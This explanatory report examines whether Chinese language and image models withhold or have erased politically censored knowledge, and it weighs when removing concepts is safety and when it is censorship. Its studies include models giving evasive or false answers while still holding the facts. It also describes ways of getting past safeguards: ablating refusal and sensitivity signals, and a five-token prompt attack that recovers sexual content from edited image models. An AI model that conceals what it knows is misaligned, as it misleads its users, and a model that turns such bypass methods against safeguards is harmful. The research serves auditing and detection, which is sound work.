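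Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two, initially gave 26 per cent of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues then trained it on examples of honest answers unrelated to the censored subjects, and the figure rose to 73 per cent. The training examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have held them already or inferred them from related knowledge. It also could not have copied them from a Western model, since the method generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples themselves.

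Training on ordinary chat examples also made the model's answers more truthful, so the honesty training may not have worked mainly by teaching honesty. Perhaps almost any new training weakens the tendency to censor, which would still mean that the model had retained the facts. However, training on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the model's answers less truthful.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge their own earlier answers as if another model had written them. The models detected false answers almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that had supplied the list of facts. They must therefore have held enough information to recognise the falsehoods they had produced.

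Methods that did not change the weights also made answers more truthful in three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three had initially scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. However, no method removed all the falsehoods.

The choice of questions limits what the study can show about erasure. Another AI model wrote 960 questions, and Casademunt and colleagues put them to Qwen3-32B and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They favored questions the model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused. If Alibaba had completely erased a subject, the model would never have answered truthfully about it, so this preference could have excluded questions about that subject. The study shows that the models withhold facts about many famous subjects, but it can't rule out that they have lost others.

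The 27 per cent of facts that the smaller model did not give are also hard to interpret. It may never have learned some of them, may still have been withholding others, or may just have left some out, as even a well-informed person would in ten answers.

### Removing the signal for political sensitivity

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tried to separate whether a model recognises that a political question is sensitive from whether it changes its answer because of that.

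The first part of Frank's study used probes, simple programs that predict something from a model's internal signals. In all nine models tested, the probes perfectly separated sensitive questions from ordinary ones. They also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology, and even succeeded when Frank shuffled the labels at random. With only 48 questions and thousands of internal signals, a probe can find some difference between any two groups.

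Frank therefore trained the probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. Their best average accuracy was between 94 and 100 per cent, depending on the model, so the models have a general signal for political sensitivity. This signal doesn't necessarily lead to censorship, since it is also present in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and in the Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B, which refused none of the political questions in English. It also doesn't show what a model knows about an event, because a model could recognise "Tiananmen" as a sensitive word without knowing what happened there.

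Frank then removed the signal from four models while they answered: GLM-4-9B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B. All four stopped refusing. Removing unrelated signals, such as the one for formality, had much less effect. Human raters classified the answers. According to Frank, three of the models answered accurately, while Qwen3-8B invented history.

| Kind of answer | Other three models, signal intact | Other three models, signal removed | Qwen3-8B, signal removed |
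|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Evasive, in line with the party's position | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Wrong event, wrong date or generic filler | 15.6% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Number of answers | 32 | 32 | 96 |

The result for the three models is little evidence that the signal had been hiding many facts. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 after the signal was removed, which could easily be chance. There was also little censorship to remove, since GLM-4-9B had refused only five of a separate set of 48 prompts, Phi-4-mini three and the DeepSeek model two. Phi-4-mini is an American model, so it is useful for comparison but provides no evidence about how Chinese companies censor their models. The experiment does show that removing the signal left the models' factual knowledge mostly intact.

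Frank also found that GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, including pointed ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The weights therefore contain the information, at least in English. Refusal training that used mainly Chinese examples would explain the difference, but so would an edit made in Chinese, because edits often transfer poorly between languages.

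### What the Qwen exception could mean

With the signal removed, Qwen3-8B described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao's government invited criticism. Of the 96 answers, 39 per cent concerned the wrong event and another 20 per cent gave a wrong date. These errors match the table's prediction for a model that has lost the information.

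Frank's explanation is that in Qwen3-8B the signal for political sensitivity also carries information about the subject, so removing it also removed the details that identify the event as Tiananmen. The model still had to write about a historical event, so it wrote about a different one. On this view, the model had the facts until the experiment removed them, in effect a crude and temporary erasure.

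The strength of the intervention may also have caused some of the errors. The 96 answers come from interventions of several strengths, and the model wrote less coherently at the highest. Raters classed 19 per cent of all the answers as garbled. A wrong answer from a model whose writing has degraded is weak evidence of what knowledge it had before the intervention.

It is also possible that Alibaba had already removed the facts and that the refusals hid their absence. Three other results make this less likely.

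Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, examined the same model, Qwen3-8B. They trained a program on 100 million pairs of internal signals from Qwen and Meta's Llama 3.1 to separate features the two models share from features only one has. One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's position. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they turned the feature up and gave a more truthful answer when they turned the feature down.

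They tested the feature on 30 prompts. The AI judge rated how closely the answers followed the party's position and how coherent they were, but not their accuracy. The evidence for more truthful answers therefore consists of individual examples, as it does in the study by Cyberey and Evans. Even so, a model that had lost all knowledge of the event could not have given more truthful answers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also turned off a feature that makes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. The model stopped refusing, but in most cases it made up the text instead of reciting it correctly. Getting an answer after removing a refusal is therefore not enough to show that a model has the information, and someone also has to check whether the answer is true.

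The second result comes from Frank's own study. When he removed the signal for harmful requests in general, instead of the political one, Qwen3-8B never named a wrong event in 48 answers. More than half of the answers were still refusals or evasions, 13 per cent were partly factual, and none was fully accurate. At least some of the facts must therefore have been in the model.

Third, Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested the base version of Qwen3-8B, before Alibaba trained it to chat. For each of 31 facts, Sanchez compared the probability the model gave to a true statement with the probabilities it gave to false ones. The true statement had the highest probability for eight of the nine most neutrally worded facts. The model gave a much higher probability to the statement that the Chinese government used military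 force against civilian protesters at Tiananmen than to any false alternative, such as that the events were a peaceful patriotic celebration.

The model favored the true statement for only 14 of the 31 facts, and for only one of the five with the most provocative wording. Sanchez takes this as a sign that the model suppresses what it knows when the wording becomes more critical. But the groups differ in their facts as well as their wording. The neutral Tiananmen statement is about the use of troops, while the provocative one is about later censorship of the subject. The base model may have been trained on less text about the censorship, or on more text that denies it. Alibaba had not yet trained this version to refuse, so the training data explains the result at least as well as suppression does.

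Sanchez's results on neutral facts show that the base model contained basic information about Tiananmen, so missing data cannot explain the exception, in which the later version wrote about Pearl Harbor. This finding and the more truthful answers that Jiralerspong and Bricken obtained from the later version favour Frank's explanation over erasure. A direct test would be to ask both versions the same questions and check every answer for accuracy.

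### Why trained refusal is the likeliest mechanism

Most of this evidence suggests that the models withhold knowledge they still have. R1 answered when it reasoned first, the smaller Qwen3 model gave nearly three times as many facts after unrelated training, and GLM-Z1 answered questions in English that it refused in Chinese. These results are hard to reconcile with thorough erasure of the subjects tested, and only Frank's Qwen result looks like erasure.

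The changes also seem to come from training done after the base model was complete. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adjusted the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 until its internal signals matched those of the chat version on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such gap. Alibaba's later training had therefore changed how the model processes these questions in particular. The study does not show what Alibaba intended.

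An edit that only redirects answers could also leave facts in the weights for researchers to recover. Such an edit would fit some of the individual results, but it explains the overall pattern poorly. R1 gives similar stock replies to thousands of differently worded questions on dozens of subjects, from individual dissidents to international relations. Editing methods for language models change one fact at a time or a list of facts, and their effects often don't extend to rewordings or related questions, while further training generalises much more easily.

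*R1dacted* shows that a model can learn to censor from a few examples. It trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. In a variant with only ten censored answers, all using the same refusal, it censored 98.5 per cent. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects absent from the training examples.

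The spread would be an advantage for a company that has to cover a broad and vaguely defined set of political risks, though a defect for someone who wanted to remove a single fact. Trained refusal also helps a model meet the Chinese national standard, whose test requires models to decline certain questions. A company that can train refusal with a few dozen examples has little reason to edit facts one by one.

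The audits suggest that slanted answers can also come from training data alone. A model may then be more likely to give the official account of an event, even though its weights also contain the other account. Researchers could recover that other account the same way they would recover a deliberately withheld fact, so recovery alone can't show whether a company trained the model to withhold it.

Like the audits, these studies tested well-known taboos, so they would probably miss the erasure of an obscure subject. They also do not cover DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.8 Max, two of the newer models that audits have found to be censored. None of the studies repeated its tests on a model from which someone had deliberately erased a political subject, so it is uncertain how reliably their methods would distinguish a thorough edit from a persistent refusal.

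### Image generators

None of these studies tested a model that generates images. The models that Yang and colleagues audited and the Qwen3-VL model that Casademunt and colleagues trained take images as input and answer in words. We can therefore infer little from their results about whether a Chinese image generator has lost its knowledge of a dissident's face. This gap matters because concept editing is better developed for image generators, and these models cannot decline a request in words.

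Suppose a downloaded image model draws well-known politicians correctly but draws a stranger when the prompt contains a dissident's name. The company might have edited the weights, or the training data might have contained too few pictures captioned with the dissident's name. Neither a filter nor a refusal could be the cause, because the downloaded copy runs without a filter and the model has no way to refuse a prompt.

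Researchers could search for other inputs that produce the face, as Lu and colleagues did with models they had edited themselves. If the search succeeded, the face would be in the weights, and a lack of pictures would no longer explain the failure. This would not prove that anyone had edited the model. A company could have kept the photographs in the training data and deleted only the name from the captions, so that the model learned the face without connecting it to the name. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need an earlier version of the weights or a record of how the company trained the model.

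## When removing a concept is safety and when it is censorship

Companies can use the same methods to remove a dissident's face from an image model, to stop the model from imitating a living painter, or to stop it from producing sexual images of children. A record of how a company trained its model could prove that someone removed the face on purpose, but it would not settle whether the removal was censorship. That depends on who chose the target, why they chose it, and whether anyone can object.

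### Deleting information and blocking it

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, distinguishes deleting information, which makes it unavailable, from blocking it, which leaves it in existence but makes it harder to reach. As an example of deletion, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, Britain's data protection regulator required the political consultancy to delete the data it held. An example of blocking is the 2014 ruling by the European Union's highest court that Google had to leave a Spanish man's financial history out of its search results. The information stayed online, where people could still find it by searching from another region or through a VPN, a service that disguises the user's location.

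Blocking access to information costs less than deleting it and is easier to reverse. It also seemed to be the only practical remedy for chatbots, because a trained model doesn't store information about a person in a separate file that an engineer could erase. Floridi hoped that machine unlearning would make it possible to delete information from a chatbot instead of only preventing the chatbot from sharing it.

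Floridi also warns that autocrats could misuse unlearning for censorship and propaganda, on a scale he compares with *1984*. Developers could overuse it by training on whatever they like and removing things only when someone complains, or neglect it because blocking takes far fewer resources. Overuse and neglect have political counterparts. If removing a name takes seconds, an official has little reason to keep the list short. And a government that can easily block an answer may see no need to delete anything.

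Floridi's argument excludes image generators and content that is illegal in itself. The second exclusion separates deleting private or copyrighted material from censorship. But Chinese law bans much political content, and most countries ban sexual images of children, so illegality alone is not enough to tell which of these removals is censorship.

Lu and colleagues also found that most edits steer a model away from a concept without removing it. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without it. They would call most other removals suppression, editing or alignment, whose goals, they note, often depend on policy. The distinction matters here because calling the removal of a dissident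 from a model "unlearning" makes a political decision sound like a technical duty to forget.

In Floridi's terms, a concept edit is usually a form of blocking. Unlike Google's block, it applies wherever the edited model is used, so a VPN does not help someone whose copy contains the edit.

### How developers describe their methods

Developers mostly present editing as a safety measure. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that UCE lets designers make image models "more responsible and beneficial for society". The limitations they list are biases that compound one another and a loss of image quality when an edit covers too many artists, but they do not list censorship.

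Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, warned that someone could use their erasure method maliciously, "such as erasing historical events". Similar warnings now appear in work on language models. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) mentions the deletion of facts, and *Replay What Matters* (2026) adds that unlearning could "obscure accountability". *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly mentions censorship, but argues that benefits such as safer models and copyright compliance outweigh the risk. Its ethics statement does not estimate how likely or how harmful the censorship would be.

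Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) worry in *CE-SDWV* about "over-censorship", in which a system meant to remove sexual images or a protected style also suppresses legitimate art. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes removing celebrity faces as a way to meet ethical and legal standards. The misuse it warns about is running the method in reverse to make a model produce more explicit images, which is the opposite of censorship.

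*ACE* (2025), a paper on another erasure method, comes closest to proposing political removal as a service. It suggests that developers could adapt a model to "different markets" by removing culturally sensitive concepts as required. It also objects to erasing women or an ethnic group from a model and calls for content guidelines. It doesn't discuss what a company should do if a market's government requires such a removal.

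### Does only the target matter?

*ACE* also argues for neutrality, saying that the method does not distinguish ethical from unethical erasures because "it's a tool". The mathematics supports this view, since UCE treats the names of a dissident and a painter in the same way. If the tool is neutral, whoever typed the dissident's name is to blame for the removal. Restricting the tool would mainly hurt people with good reasons to use it, such as artists who want their styles removed.

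Whether an edit is acceptable depends on more than its target. Grebe and colleagues classify their removal of Angela Merkel, Albert Einstein and two cartoon characters as "rights protection". That label would fit Merkel's removal if she had asked a company to take her face out of its model. The same edit, with the same code and resulting weights, would be political censorship if a government of her opponents had ordered it to prevent flattering pictures of her.

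A method's design also affects how well it suits a censor. After ACE removed the concept of cats from a model, a prompt for a cat might produce a dog, whereas the older method MACE tended to produce an empty background or an incoherent picture. When prompted for a painting in the style of Van Gogh, the ACE model produced a coherent picture in another style. MACE's pictures were often so distorted that the removal was obvious.

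*ACE* counts the method's plausible substitutes as an advantage, and for most users they are, but they also hide the edit. Researchers who compete on image quality will tend to develop methods whose effects are hard to see, even if none of them wants to help a censor. *ACE* suggests that developers could instead specify what replaces a removed object, such as an empty background. A visible notice would make the edit clearer still.

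### What the makers of a tool owe

If design affects misuse, the designers bear some responsibility for that misuse. They can't claim they were unaware of the danger, since Heng and Soh described it in 2023. In 2025 Youssef and colleagues called on researchers to develop countermeasures against malicious editing.

A reasonable reply is that withholding these methods would achieve little. UCE solves an ordinary least-squares problem, which many engineers could work out themselves, and Chinese companies already have filters and refusal training. Publication also helps people who want to detect censorship. Lu and colleagues, for example, learned to find traces of erased concepts by editing models themselves.

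This is a strong argument against secrecy, but it doesn't remove the duty to make misuse easier to detect. *PURGE* (2026), which introduces a method for removing a whole class of data, discusses the related danger that a company could hide evidence of its model's bias. The paper notes that the procedure leaves logs an auditor could check later. But the company that runs the procedure also controls the logs and could delete them.

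Other developers mostly rely on requests. Grebe and colleagues encourage careful governance, independent evaluation and transparency about erased concepts. Tu and colleagues ask for human oversight and "transparent reporting of erased concepts". A company acting in good faith might follow this advice, but a government that wants to hide a removal has no reason to.

### Is every restriction censorship?

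One could reject the distinction between safety and censorship and call every restriction on a model's output censorship, including those of Western companies, and there is a good case for doing so. Zhang and colleagues, whose list of risks follows company policies, include political content because it "provokes public controversy", but good satire often provokes controversy too. The user is denied a caricature whether an American company blocks it to avoid controversy or a Chinese company blocks it to protect social stability.

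The law can also push private companies to remove too much, which Liu and colleagues relate to the legal idea of collateral censorship. This can happen in any country that punishes companies for what they let through but not for what they wrongly remove.

Still, a private refusal usually leaves the user with alternatives. Someone refused by Midjourney can try a competitor or download an open-weight model, whereas a state can bind every provider in the country and punish those that disobey. This difference matters less when a few companies dominate the market or all follow the same policy. The open image models that Zhang and colleagues tested restricted political content little. PixArt produced explicit pornography for only 21 per cent of the relevant prompts, probably because of a safeguard in its weights, but drew political figures for 83 per cent.

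Calling every restriction censorship also leaves no separate word for what is wrong with hiding a massacre, because the same word would cover blocking sexual images of children. Still, the objection shows that a company's nationality cannot determine whether a restriction is censorship, so Western companies should have to answer the same questions as Chinese ones.

Calling every restriction safety would be just as misleading. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. According to the translators' notes to the Standardization Administration of China's standard, its drafters used "security" in their English title. The translators mostly use "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate attacks. The standard lists political content beside discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a company could truthfully report that its model had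 become safer when the only change was that it no longer drew a dissident.

### Questions that separate the cases

International law already has a test for restrictions on expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information through any medium. A government may restrict this freedom only if it meets three conditions:

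- **Legality:** a law provides for the restriction, and it is public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity:** the restriction serves that aim, does not do disproportionate harm, and no milder measure would work.

Six questions help to apply these conditions to an edited model.

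| Question | Condition it helps to test | Answer that suggests censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Legality and necessity | The official or party that the content would embarrass |
| Under what law? | Legality | None, or one so vague that companies have to guess |
| Is the list public? | Legality | Even the categories are secret |
| Can anyone appeal? | Necessity, and the treaty's separate right to a remedy | No, or only to whoever ordered the removal |
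| How narrow is the target? | Necessity | A whole person or event, when a limit on certain images would do |
| Is the user told? | The right to a remedy | No, and the model supplies a plausible substitute |

The six questions don't cover the aim of a removal, which needs separate attention. A government could pass a clear law, publish its list of removed concepts and allow appeals, and still be using the removals to hide a crime.

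The Chinese standard has features of both safety regulation and censorship. It refers to national security, which is a legitimate aim under Article 19, but also to the "national image", which is not. It requires providers to disclose the limitations of their services, accept complaints and set a time limit for handling them. But it does not require them to disclose which subjects they have removed, and it provides no independent body to hear appeals.

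China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, so unlike the United States, it is not bound by Article 19. The treaty also places duties on governments, not directly on companies. Critics can still use the questions to judge a restriction that a company chose itself, but a bad answer does not mean the company has broken the treaty.

The necessity condition also applies to the choice between a filter and an edit. The operator of a filter can make an exception for a historian or switch it off after a month. An edit affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, in every country and for every purpose. If a filter would work, an edit is hard to defend as the mildest option. But users of an open-weight model can remove a filter, so an edit may be the mildest measure that has any effect.

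### Four targets

Sexual images of children are the clearest case for removal. Legislatures have passed public laws banning them to protect children's rights. A company can tell users that it blocks this category without publishing search terms that could help offenders. It can also keep the target narrow, without removing every picture of a child or every nude in art.

Editing is a weak safeguard here, though. In tests with simple prompts for nudity, Grebe and colleagues found that UCE suppressed explicit content in only 27 of 100 pictures from FLUX, while their own method did so in 90. Tu and colleagues recovered sexual content from a UCE-edited model about 80 per cent of the time with an attack that adds five tokens to the start of a prompt. None of these tests involved images of children, but a determined offender would probably try the same tricks. A company should therefore also keep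 such material out of the training data.

Removing a living artist's style is a less clear case. The names that Gandikota and colleagues use to explain UCE include Kelly McKernan, an artist who joined a lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. If McKernan asked a company to remove the style and the company announced the removal, the person with the most at stake would have made the decision and users would know about it.

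The legal basis for requiring the removal of an artist's style is weaker, because copyright generally protects particular works and not styles. Removal would also hinder parody and could make the model worse at reproducing the styles of similar artists. These harms are reasons to keep the edit narrow and give people a way to complain, but they do not make the artist's request political censorship. A government order to remove a political cartoonist's style would be political censorship, even if the government cited copyright.

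Removing a head of state's likeness from a model before an election is harder still to judge. Realistic fakes can mislead voters, and preventing that is a legitimate aim. But the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has said that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, and a ban on their likeness would remove satire as well as fakes. Labelling generated images, or banning only realistic pictures of events that never happened, would restrict less.

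It also matters who decides and how long the restriction lasts. A president who orders the ban stands to gain from it, whereas an independent electoral commission could apply the same rule to every candidate. Before the 2024 election, Midjourney blocked images of both Biden and Trump, and the company could lift the block afterwards.

An edit would remain in downloaded copies after the vote, and it might not affect the candidates equally. After Grebe and colleagues used another method, EraseFlow, to remove Merkel, Mandela, Clinton and Obama were recognisable in only 17 per cent of pictures on average. An edit that removed a president could therefore also remove the challengers. An announced, temporary filter that covered all the candidates might meet the necessity condition, but an unannounced edit almost certainly would not.

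Removing a massacre from a model is censorship in nearly any realistic case. Graphic pictures can distress survivors and fakes can distort what happened, which are reasons to limit gore or false images but not to stop a model from showing that the massacre took place. If government forces did the killing, the government has an interest in hiding it and should not decide whether people may see it. Even with a clear law and a right of appeal, the removal would be unacceptable because hiding a crime is not a legitimate aim under Article 19. The Human Rights Committee also considers laws that punish opinions about historical facts to be incompatible with the treaty.

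A safety edit could have a similar effect by accident. Grebe and colleagues removed "bloody gore" from FLUX. With simple prompts, gore appeared in every picture before the edit and in none after it. An edit like this might also make a massacre harder to depict. To tell this accident from deliberate censorship, an auditor could ask the model for pictures of the massacre's memorial, the crowd beforehand or the funerals. If the model draws other memorials and funerals well but fails on these, the removal of gore is a poor explanation for the failure.

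The massacre case also shows that censorship can succeed with a weaker edit than child protection needs. Liu and colleagues cite research by Roberts on how censorship can work through friction, where small obstacles deter many people even if determined users can get around them. An edit that would not stop an offender may therefore still hide a massacre from most people.

### Would a censor choose to edit?

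For a model that runs on a company's own servers, a censor would usually prefer a filter, because filters are cheap and easy to change. This helps a government whose list of banned subjects changes with its politics, since an official who falls from favour one year may be back in favour the next.

A filter can also identify users who ask for forbidden material. The Chinese standard requires providers to monitor what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter such material. An edit alone does not identify these users, because the model returns a substitute. Liu and colleagues also review research showing that authoritarian governments have reasons to tolerate some criticism, which can reveal misconduct by officials. A government that wants to use criticism this way needs controls it can adjust.

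Editing a model hides a removal better than blocking prompts does. Users can infer from a blocked prompt that the subject is sensitive, and someone could extract a keyword list from a phone, whereas edited weights contain no readable list of names. Researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, as Liu and colleagues point out, but only the user who made a request sees the refusal. If the model produces a convincing substitute instead of refusing, even that user may not notice the removal.

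Edits are part of the model's weights, so they also affect people who run the model without a filter. A government that wanted to influence users abroad would have more reason to require edits than one concerned only with domestic chatbots.

The Chinese image models that Zhang and colleagues tested show little sign of broad political editing. CogView4, developed by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, drew political figures for 95 per cent of the relevant prompts, HiDream for 94.5 per cent and DeepSeek's Janus-Pro for 83 per cent. The Western models in the test ranged from 91 to 97 per cent. UCE cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate to 24 per cent, so a similar edit to the Chinese models should have been easy to see.

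The test would have missed a narrower edit, because most of its prompts named leaders rather than dissidents. The Chinese models also came out before the national standard took effect in November 2025. Even so, the result fits Floridi's prediction that easy blocking would compete with unlearning, as does the evidence that Chinese language models mostly withhold information they still contain.

### Disclosure and independent audits

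The most common proposal is that companies should disclose what they erase. Disclosing only that a model has "unlearned" something would not be useful. Yoon, Jun and No want researchers to tie such terms to explicit guarantees and a reference model. A company that followed this principle would state whether it had removed the influence of certain data or only suppressed an output, and would name the original model for comparison. It would also list the concepts it had edited, or only their category if a detailed list would help offenders.

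Voluntary disclosure of erased concepts would mainly show which companies are honest. A censor would keep a list of erased dissidents secret because publishing it would draw attention to them, and a government could forbid companies to publish such a list. Platforms that distribute open-weight models could require uploaders to declare which concepts they erased before accepting a model. A false declaration would give the platform grounds to remove the model, but someone would have to discover that it was false.

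Independent auditors could most easily check what was removed from a model if they had the original weights for comparison. Developers could deposit a copy of those weights with a trusted archive before making any edits. This would not work if a developer refused, or if it had filtered the concept out of the training data and no uncensored version had ever existed.

Without the original model, auditors have to test the model they have with prompts. *ACE* notes that nobody can try every prompt to prove that a concept is gone. Human rights groups and exiled journalists could suggest little-known people and events that auditors would not think to try, but if the model fails to draw them, the cause might still be a lack of training data. Auditors would also need legal permission to test for sexual images of children, since producing them can be a crime even in a test.

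An audit's result also depends on who sets its questions. China already requires safety assessments, which check that a model does not produce banned political content. A model that retained no information about a massacre could do well on that part of the test.
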